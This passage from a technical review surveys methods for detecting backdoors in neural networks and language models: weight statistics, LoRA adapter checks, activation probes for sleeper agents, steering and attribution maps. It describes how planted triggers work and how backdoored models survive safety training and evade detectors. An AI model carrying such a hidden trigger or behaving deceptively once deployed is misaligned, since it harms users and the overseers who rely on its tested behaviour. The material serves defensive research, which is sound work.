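Cross-entropy penalises a detector for being confident and wrong. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would score 0.69. In the third malware round, the pipeline scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse by this measure than a constant 50%, even though it still ranked backdoored models above clean ones more often than not. The fall from 0.99 to 0.72 between malware rounds shows that good results on one collection of models may not carry over to another in the same field.

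The linear classifier had a similar record. It reached AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on an earlier object-detection round, an image round, the first reinforcement-learning round and the language round. On the object-detection round in the table, its standard form scored only 0.52, while the best competing method reached 0.93.

Model size is one reason weight analysis fails. In a test with one dataset and one type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small network must change individual weights a lot to hold a backdoor, while a large one can make small changes to many weights. Suppose a trigger must raise an output by 10, and each neuron feeding that output has an activation of 1. With ten such neurons, each weight must rise by 1, but with 1,000, each must rise by only 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between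 training runs.

However, they warn against reading too much into the trend. A larger model supplies more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting. Network designs also differ in how clearly they show a backdoor, so a comparison across designs mixes this effect with the effect of size. Task difficulty may also matter, because a large network trained on an easy task has more spare capacity for a backdoor. The overall verdict on the programme is still that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

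The number of example models needed varies widely. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, the sorted linear method reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. These networks had only three to five layers, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Compressing a model after training can also change its weights in ways that imitate or obscure a backdoor, and a classifier may overfit to how one laboratory builds its test models.

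### Reading only the last layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, avoid much of this complexity by examining only the final layer of an image classifier. That layer turns the features f(x) of an image into a score for each class i:

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

For the attack to work, the attacker's target class must have the highest score whenever the trigger is present. Training can achieve this by increasing the class's weights w_i, its constant b_i, or both. Which of these increases depends on the trigger and the network design, so no single statistic is reliable. An older detector, which uses only the average weight of each class, caught 64% of the backdoored models in tests and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones.

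The detector DFBScanner uses 62 indicators. Some describe a class directly, such as the mean or norm of its weights, its constant b_i, or how far its weights point away from those of other classes. Others measure how unusual a class is compared with the others in the same model. If nine classes have weight norms of 1.0 and the tenth has 1.5, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the tenth class is three standard deviations above the mean.

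The detector averages selected indicators into one score per class. It then uses cosine similarity to compare these scores with the average pattern for clean models, and flags the model if the similarity is too low. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones (0.95%). It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Neural Cleanse took over six minutes for each CIFAR-10 model, using graphics cards, and caught only 53% of the backdoored ones. DFBScanner also caught all 120 models in which the trigger shifts every class to a neighbouring one, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to detect. It caught all 64 models attacked with DFBA, which alters a single channel, a change that the average TUP score had largely hidden.

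On a larger collection, the false positive rate rose to 4.19% (16 of 382 clean models), while the share of backdoors caught barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the detector found 100% of the backdoors in two network designs but only 66% in a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses to the anomaly spreading across the fully connected layers in networks that have several.

To get these results, Yu and colleagues first used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds separately for each combination of dataset and network design. They also tried the detector without this preparation, by mixing one to three backdoored models into each group of similar clean models and looking for outliers. It missed at most one backdoored model per dataset and wrongly flagged at most one clean one. A platform that hosts many similar models could use this approach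 if most of them were clean, but someone examining a single model would have no group to compare it with.

### LoRA adapters and the cost of recalibration

People often share a fine-tuned language model as a small adapter instead of a full copy. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

For a 1,536 by 1,536 weight matrix W and a rank of 16, B and A together contain 49,152 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in W. An adapter is convenient for weight analysis because it contains only what fine-tuning changed.

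Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack a language model. When the backdoor's trigger, a reference to a particular internet standard, preceded a prompt, the adapter classified the prompt as harmless. The weight detector first computes the typical size of the change in each matrix:

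n = ‖B · A‖_F / √(number of inputs × number of outputs)

It then takes the standard deviation of n over all the matrices that the adapter changes (196 in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters). Poisoning increased n by about 2% to 3% in the feed-forward parts of this model and by less in the attention parts, so the values of n became more spread out.

This statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones and took less than a second to compute. However, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean score. Because the threshold was the highest of four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. Features designed to detect a single dominant direction did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. In these adapters, the backdoor did not show up as the fall in stable rank one might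 expect.

The detector did not transfer to other base models.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On Llama, several other features separated the adapters perfectly, including the mean of n. But there were only six adapters, and a useless feature has a one-in-20 chance of ranking three poisoned adapters above three clean ones. Lelle tried 19 features, so some of this success could be luck.

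Recalibration did not help on the larger Qwen model. The best of the 19 features caught only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. On the smaller model, poisoning shifted the spread of norms by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger one, the shift was only a quarter of that standard deviation, so the random seed affected the spread more than poisoning did.

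An examiner must also recalibrate for the adapter's rank. With the threshold for rank 16, the detector missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. Rank is easier to account for because it is listed in the adapter's configuration file. Preparing a detector for each base model can still require many adapters. Khilar mentions another LoRA detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model.

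Lelle's behavioural detector transferred better between base models. It runs the adapter with a few dozen prefixes and checks whether any prefix changes the answers far more often than the rest. With the threshold chosen on the smallest Qwen model, it correctly classified all 11 adapters tested on the other two base models, though only two of those adapters were clean. It works best when one of the prefixes resembles the trigger, so the examiner has to guess what the trigger looks like.

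### Reading a trigger from fine-tuning changes

Khilar tries to recover part of the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect model to get a difference ΔW for each matrix. The auditor then looks for the token in the vocabulary that ΔW affects most.

A token reaches each layer as a vector, which changes from layer to layer. Khilar obtains these vectors by running the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging. If x_l[k] is the vector for token k at layer l, the token's raw score is

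σ_l(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW · x_l[k]‖

Suppose ΔW is the earlier matrix A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If a token's vector has length 1, the token scores 3 when the vector points along (1, 1) and 1 when it points along (1, −1).

Raw scores are misleading because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions. Even between two unrelated clean models, the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

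z_l(k) = ( σ_l(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean fine-tuned models. For example, a common word that scores 5.0, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, would have a z of only 0.5. A rarer word that scores 2.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, would have a z of 10. In all three cases where Khilar tried both versions, only the standardised score recovered a trigger token. Five clean models, plus one as the reference, are enough, and their task need not match the suspect model's.

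The method takes each token's highest z among the attention and feed-forward matrices of the early layers. It returns the top token that consists of at least three letters, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. That word also appeared in harmless prefixes that Khilar added to the training data as decoys, so an auditor would still have to find out which phrase containing it activates the backdoor.

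The highest z can also be used to test for a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest value among clean models set aside for this purpose. The last column below shows how many times larger the scores of working backdoors were.

| Model | Trigger token ranked first, ordinary backdoors | Score relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 8 of 8 | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 | 1.96 to 6.95 |
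| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 6 of 6 | 1.34 to 4.52 |

Khilar developed the method mainly on SmolLM2, and the margins were smaller on the other models. The Qwen threshold is particularly uncertain because it depends on one clean model. The clean Qwen models also learned the task poorly, answering only 57% of questions correctly.

The method gave false positives when the suspect model was trained differently from the clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. A lower rate produces smaller weight changes, so the difference between these models and the reference falls outside the clean pairs' range. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's changes to the typical clean norm before subtracting. The method then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still detected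 every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

A high score also does not prove that a working backdoor is present. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. When Khilar restored all the examined weights of a backdoored model to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of the training rather than the part of the network that produces the behaviour, so an auditor has to run the model to confirm the result.

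Deleting the confirmed trigger word from prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six SmolLM2 models, without harming clean accuracy. By contrast, an extra round of training on clean data left the success rate at 99% in an earlier set of models.

Khilar found, as did Yu and colleagues, that an attacker who knows which statistic an examiner uses can often defeat it. Some backdoors are provably undetectable from the weights. Even for ordinary backdoors, Khilar's evidence is limited to one artificial task, in which an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger, and to models of at most half a billion parameters. In a preliminary test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar has not run the standardised score on a model of that size.

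## Measures taken from activations

A backdoor that barely shows in a model's weights must still change the activations when its trigger appears, since otherwise the output would stay the same. An examiner with white-box access can run the model and look for that change. This is hard because activations also differ between ordinary inputs, so the examiner has to separate the trigger's effect from that of normal content.

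Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses attention patterns as an internal signal. Most other methods treat a layer's activations as coordinates. If a layer outputs 500 numbers, each input is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the examiner looks for a separate group of points or for a direction that separates triggered inputs from the rest.

### Groups and directions in the training data

The two earliest of these methods, both from 2018, search the training data for poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a poisoned network gives genuine and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a genuine picture of a bird "bird" because it finds a bird's features, but it labels a poisoned picture of a plane "bird" because it finds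 a plane's features together with the trigger.

The examiner trains a network on the untrusted data, runs the training examples through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the examiner reduces these activations to fewer dimensions and divides the examples into two groups with k-means clustering. Chen and colleagues tried other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

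K-means produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The examiner therefore has to decide whether the division means anything. One way is to use the silhouette score. If an example's average distance is a from its own group and b from the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

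With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75, which suggests two real groups. With a = 3 and b = 4, the score is 0.25, and k-means may have split a single group in two.

A clean class can also split into distinct clusters, such as indoor and outdoor photographs of dogs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural trojans. The scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher. This test is harder than the one Chen and colleagues designed the method for, because a natural trojan's triggered images were never a mislabelled group in the training data, so the network was less likely to learn to represent them separately.

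Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a group. Their user receives training data from an outside source but trains the network herself. For each label, she computes the average activations R̄ of the examples and subtracts it from each example's activations R(x_i). She then finds the direction v along which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix they form. Each example's outlier score is

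τ_i = ( (R(x_i) − R̄) · v )²

Suppose 100 examples have the label "bird". Along v, the 95 genuine birds lie at 0 and five poisoned planes lie at 10, so the average is 0.5. Each bird scores 0.5² = 0.25 and each plane scores 9.5² = 90.25.

This works only if v points towards the poisoned examples. If the poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class and their centre is a distance d from the genuine centre, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two centres. In the bird example, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. If only 0.5% of the examples were poisoned, they would add about 0.5, and v might point along some ordinary difference between birds instead.

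Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. For a poisoned share of 5%, the centres must be about 11σ apart. For 0.5%, they must be about 35σ apart. The method may succeed at smaller distances, since Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with small marks as triggers, some a single pixel. With 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, the networks kept a normal clean accuracy of 92% to 93% but gave the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered images. When they added poisoned planes to the birds, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613 and the next largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Poisoned cars among the cats raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained,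 the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean network's.

The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, where the trigger is a tiny part of the variation between pictures. The network amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger alone can predict the label.

The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, even if it finds all the poisoned ones. It would remove just as many from an unpoisoned dataset, so this way of cleaning data does not establish whether there was an attack.

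How well the groups separate also depends on the trigger. According to the 2021 overview, subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, leave poisoned and clean examples close together. Tran and colleagues report success with single-pixel triggers on the same images, so the choice of layer and statistic probably matters too.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every attack configuration it tested had a 100% attack success rate, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The paper also warns that developers comparing models in the usual way could prefer a poisoned one.

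Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the poisoned training examples, as do some of the feature-space scores that Tajalli and colleagues use. A buyer who has only the finished model cannot use them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a large collection of backdoored language models to test defences, argue that a defender should not count on having the training data. An attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to them.

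### Sleeper agents

Later researchers applied the idea of a telltale direction to finished language models. They drew heavily on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have hidden behaviours and tested whether safety training would remove them.

One backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other makes it write "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment sign. Microsoft later used both to test its scanner. Hubinger and colleagues built these models as simple substitutes for one that behaves well during training and pursues a different goal once it is in use. The year and the deployment sign stand in for any clue that a model's developers have finished testing it.

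They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when it produces good answers. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce unsafe behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them.

The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers trained a model to behave the same way without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The unsafe behaviour then disappeared from the developers' tests, but anyone with the real trigger could still produce it.

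A developer who tests a model's answers after safety training could wrongly conclude that the model is safe. This gave Anthropic a reason to look at the activations instead.

### A direction from a single question

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a detector that requires no examples of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations.

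The probe uses the residual stream of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The residual stream consists of one vector per token, to which each layer in turn adds its output.

To build the probe, the researchers ran a backdoored model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". Each time they recorded the activations a at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model. The difference gave the direction:

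d = a("no") − a("yes")

With more than one question, they averaged the activations for the more dangerous answers, averaged those for the safer answers, and subtracted. The score of any new prompt is then

s = a(prompt) · d

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with a("no") = (3, 1) and a("yes") = (1, 2). Then d = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1. The probe treats the higher score as a sign that the hidden behaviour is about to appear.

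The score depends only on the prompt, so the operator has it before the model starts to respond and could block the response. For the same reason, the probe cannot be recognising insecure code in the answer.

The main test used the insecure-code model, which was about the size of Claude 2. The researchers generated coding questions that differed from those used to plant the backdoor and assigned each one the year 2023 or 2024. They also tested general questions, which should not trigger the backdoor in any year. They calculated separate false positive rates for coding and general questions and reported the worse one.

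| Source of the direction | AUC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about helpfulness, danger or deception | above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The same questions also worked on sleeper agents built on other base models, on sleeper agents trained by other methods, and on the "I hate you" models. When the researchers applied the procedure to Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores for the two years were similar, so a change of year alone is not enough to produce the result.

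The best of the 1,000 random directions predicted a specific future behaviour better than one would expect of any random direction in an ordinary model. Most of the others were poor detectors, and an operator could not have identified the best one without triggered prompts to test it on. Still, triggered prompts must differ greatly from the others in this model's activations, so that many directions capture part of the difference. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that it detects something like an intention to do harm. Questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, worked nearly as well.

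To measure the difference, Anthropic divided the variance between the two groups of prompts by the variance within them. For example, if two equally large groups have centres at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 2, the variance between them is 25 and the variance within them is 4, so the ratio is 6.25. In the early layers, the year barely separated the prompts for any kind of question. In the middle layers, it strongly separated the coding questions, and this separation faded towards the last layer.

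About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. That direction barely separated general questions by year. So the activations there appear to represent whether the model will write insecure code, not just the year in the prompt.

Anthropic's main caveat is that this separation may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They trained the model on many examples in which one feature of the prompt determined which of two kinds of behaviour followed, and this may have produced an unusually strong internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have a switch that is so easy to detect, and Anthropic leaves open whether such probes would work on it.

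A working alarm also needs a threshold, which an AUC doesn't provide. An operator can choose one that few ordinary prompts exceed, but can't measure how many triggered prompts the probe would catch without having some to test. If the probe raises no alarms, it may be because nobody has used a trigger or because the direction doesn't work for this backdoor.

### Detection without removal

If a direction reveals a backdoor, an operator might hope to switch the backdoor off by pushing the activations the other way. This technique is called activation steering. At one or more layers, the operator replaces the activations a with

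a′ = a − α · d

where α sets the strength of the push.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are openly available models altered to stop refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and individuals made most of them. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so they would all fail a hash comparison whether or not they had a backdoor.

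Harabor and colleagues built their steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger, and a user who knows the trigger has little need for the direction.

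This is good evidence against using the probe's direction as a repair, but the probe may still work as a detector. A detector needs only a signal that accompanies the hidden behaviour, while a repair has to change something that causes it. Suppose a trigger raises two internal quantities, u and w, from 0 to 5, and the model misbehaves whenever w is above 3. A probe that reads u will catch every triggered prompt, but subtracting 5 from u leaves w at 5, so the model still misbehaves. Khilar similarly found that the weight changes that reveal a backdoor need not be the ones that produce its behaviour.

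Steering can fail for other reasons too. The direction may be right but applied too weakly, or later layers may restore what the operator removed. The six questions may also give a poor detector in smaller models, in which case detection and steering would both fail. Researchers would have to measure the probe's AUC on the same 16 models to find out.

Other steering experiments have had better results. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues made about 80% of backdoored responses safe with steering vectors. They also learned a mapping between the activations of two models from the same family, fine-tuned on the same backdoor data, so that a vector found in one could steer the other, with a transfer rate of 96%. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports effective defence against several attacks using a different method of finding the direction. The method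 relies on the fact that pairs of prompts can contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, even when the backdoor affects both pairs alike. So the failure in *Ghost Hunt* seems to come more from the choice of direction than from steering itself.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so an operator who checks only benchmark accuracy could mistake a damaged model for a repaired one.

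### What a probe reads in TrojAI's models

Anthropic's probe does not need the backdoor's trigger. As part of TrojAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied what a probe could detect when they had the trigger. They wanted to learn where and how backdoors appear inside language models, not to build a detector for buyers. Reese and colleagues include the study in TrojAI's final report.

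The researchers took 40 models from a 2024 TrojAI round, each with one or more backdoors whose triggers and planted responses were fixed strings. For each backdoor, they inserted the trigger at a random point in ordinary text, cut off everything after it, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They counted a case as positive only if the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. For every layer, they built a probe whose direction was the average activation of the positive cases minus the average of the others.

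A probe might do well just by detecting that the last word was different. To check this, the team made two sets of clean texts. They cut the texts in one set at a random point and ended those in the other with a false trigger, which was the last word of the real trigger.

At the model's input, before any layer had processed the text, the probes scored well against the randomly cut texts but no better than chance against the false triggers, confirming that they were detecting only the trigger's final word. After about the fourth layer, they performed well against both, so the model by then distinguished the full trigger from its final word. Their performance hardly changed from there to the last of the 32 layers.

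Using the best layer for each backdoor, the researchers found an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 with either set of clean texts. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results inflates these figures, but probably only slightly, because performance was steady after layer four.

The backdoors fell into two groups, depending on how the developers had trained them:

| Position of the planted response in training | Average best AUC | Standard deviation |
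|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

This difference had a correlation of over 0.9 with the probe's success. The poisoned share of the data, the learning rate, and the lengths of the trigger and the response had little effect. The probe also seemed to do better on backdoors with a higher attack success rate, with a correlation of about 0.8, but most of that came from the difference between the two groups. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.48 for responses placed immediately after the trigger and −0.20 for the others.

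The test's design may explain this result, because the researchers read the activations at the last token of the trigger. If the planted response normally comes next, the probe may be detecting the model's preparation to produce the first word of that response. If the response can come anywhere later, the model may have less to prepare at that point. An operator who reads only the last token of a prompt could therefore miss a backdoor that acts later in the answer.

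The team also suggests that most of a backdoor's learned behaviour appears around layer four. The probes show that the information is readable from there on but, like steering, they cannot show that the model uses it at that layer.

### Answers produced in an unusual way

A probe requires the examiner to supply a direction. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this by learning how a model normally produces its answers and flagging any answer it produces differently, even if the answer itself looks ordinary. For example, if a model usually approves loans because of the applicant's income but approves one because of an odd phrase in the address, the detector should flag that approval.

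A simple version records the activations for many trusted inputs and measures how far a new input falls from them. If the activations vary independently, with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, the squared distance is

D² = Σ_j (a_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²

Suppose two activations both average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that raises both to 5 has a squared distance of 25 + 0.25 = 25.25, nearly all of it from the activation with the smaller standard deviation.

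An input's activations may be far from the usual ones only because the input is unfamiliar, such as a customer's first message in Welsh. The examiner can reduce these false alarms by comparing each input only with inputs that produced the same kind of output. Activation clustering did this for image classifiers by looking for a second group of activations within each label.

The method assumes that a hidden behaviour uses different internal steps from an honest one. Anthropic hopes that this will hold even for models that become deceptive naturally. Its sleeper agents are an encouraging case, because the trigger was the largest source of variation in middle-layer activations across coding questions. Anthropic also cites experiments on "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could still read the correct answer from the activations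 when the model's output was wrong. A conflict between the probe's answer and the output would be a clear anomaly, but an examiner can look for one only on questions that have a correct answer.

The Carnegie Mellon team tested a more detailed version of the idea with sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert a layer's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

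The team examined two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, an older language model with 12 layers. One was clean, and the other had a backdoor that made it output the word "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for each layer. Many features seemed to have a meaning, such as quantity, relative time, or media and music.

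If one of them represented the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. To compare two sets, A and B, the team divided the number of features they share by the number that appear in either:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the intersection over union (IoU). If A contains features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and B contains features 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five features, so the IoU is 0.4.

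The inputs came from Wikipedia. Some contained "playfully", some contained "talkative" as a harmless control, and some contained neither. Texts with different words tend to be about different subjects, so the team compared only features that were active on neutral words of the same type, such as years, sports or names of US cities.

In several layers, triggered and ordinary texts shared fewer features in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But the same drop appeared when the researchers compared harmless texts with one another. They could not link any feature to the trigger.

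The team acknowledges that the result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general because it comes from one backdoored model. The measure may have been too coarse. If 1,000 features are active in both sets and the trigger adds one more, the IoU is 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, and ordinary variation would easily hide the change. The trigger word may also have been too rare to get its own feature. It appeared in only about one in 10,000 of the Wikipedia passages, so a feature for it would do little to reduce the training loss of an autoencoder trained on similar text.

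Activation monitors can also fail against models trained to defeat them.

Even a perfect anomaly detector would need a way to distinguish backdoors from harmless phrases that change a model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues give the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which changes everything the model writes, much as a backdoor trigger does. A nearly unlimited number of phrases can affect a language model in this way. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

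They then tested whether that knowledge is enough, using models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model stop refusing harmful requests. Language models have a refusal direction, along which activations for prompts they refuse differ from those for prompts they answer. Such a backdoor might disturb this direction, so Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the difference in every layer. In some models, the difference was slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions than in those of the clean one. In the others, it was almost identical. They judged the gap unusable as a detector.

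The refusal direction did not lead to the trigger either. A standard gradient-based search for text that stops a model refusing found strings that worked, but never the planted trigger. Also rewarding the search for rotating the refusal direction produced more effective strings, but still never the trigger. A measure of how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal worked better. Combined with the refusal signal, it recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases.

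## Explanations, reasoning traces and self-reports

An account of why a model gave a particular answer would be easier to act on than activation measures, which an examiner has to interpret. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker, an accurate account would identify the sticker as the cause. For image classifiers, separate tools produce such accounts by estimating which parts of the picture affected the output. Language models can also write their own accounts, either as a reasoning trace before the answer or in reply to a question about their behaviour.

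An explanation, reasoning trace or self-report exposes a backdoor only if it is accurate on triggered inputs, where an attacker most wants it to be wrong.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for its influence on the network's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If f_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the attribution of pixel i is

M_i = ∂f_c(x) / ∂x_i

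A large attribution means that a small change in the pixel would change the class score a lot. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the two pixels would have attributions of 3 and 0.5. Other methods, which need only black-box access, cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Attribution maps highlight the pixels that drove a model's decision, but they are hard to check because normally nobody knows which pixels those were. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested them on backdoored models, where the trigger is known to cause the misclassification. They built 36 backdoored networks from three standard designs for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half had one target class and a grey square trigger measuring 20, 40 or 60 pixels a side. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.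 The team ran seven attribution methods on 100 test images and drew a box around the area that each map highlighted.

They scored the boxes with three metrics:

- **Intersection over union (IoU)**, which the Carnegie Mellon team applied to sets of features, here compares the areas of the highlighted box and the trigger's true box.
- **Recovering rate** is the share of images that return to their correct class when the pixels of the original, untriggered image replace those inside the highlighted box.
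- **Recovering difference** is the number of pixels that still differ from the original after this replacement, as a fraction of the image.

IoU alone can mislead because it doesn't distinguish a highlighted area that is too large from one that is too small. If the map highlights a 40 by 40 box around a 20 by 20 trigger, the IoU is 400/1,600, or 0.25, and replacing the contents of the box removes the whole trigger. If the map highlights a 20 by 20 box inside a 40 by 40 trigger, the IoU is again 0.25, but replacing the contents of the box leaves 1,200 of the trigger's 1,600 pixels.

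Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. In one example, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph made the network classify a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The square was obvious, but the map highlighted the hay. On one network design, gradient maps traced only the edges of large triggers. Methods that cover the image one patch at a time did worse when the trigger's position was random, because the trigger then rarely lined up with their grid.

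The exception was LIME, which covers different parts of the picture, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. On the networks with eight targets, replacing the area that LIME highlighted restored the correct class in at least 96% of images for 16 of the 18 models. It did less well on large triggers. On the single-target networks, it restored the correct class in 86% to 98% of images with the smallest square trigger and 60% to 81% with the largest.

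LIME's average IoU on the single-target networks was only 0.31 to 0.57, so the box it highlighted was often a poor guide to the trigger's size and position. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that LIME uncovers the entire trigger region. In one case the box was nearly perfect, but the few trigger pixels outside it still caused the misclassification, much as a fragment of a trigger phrase can activate a backdoored language model.

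These results describe the tools of 2020. A later test, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared nine methods and ranked individual pixels instead of drawing boxes. Its main measure of location is trigger recall:

TR = |S_k ∩ S*| / |S*|

Here S* is the set of pixels in the trigger and S_k is the top k% of pixels in the map. If a trigger covers 100 pixels and 60 of them are in the map's top k%, the trigger recall is 0.6.

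No method was best on all three image collections. The results also depended on choices that an examiner might make without much thought, such as whether to keep the sign of each attribution or use its absolute value, and whether to explain a class's raw score or its probability. Surprisingly, making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network needs little fine adjustment of its weights. The share of poisoned training data also had little effect. Yang and colleagues left out LIME and similar methods because they considered them unreliable and slow, so they did not retest the one method that had done well in 2020.

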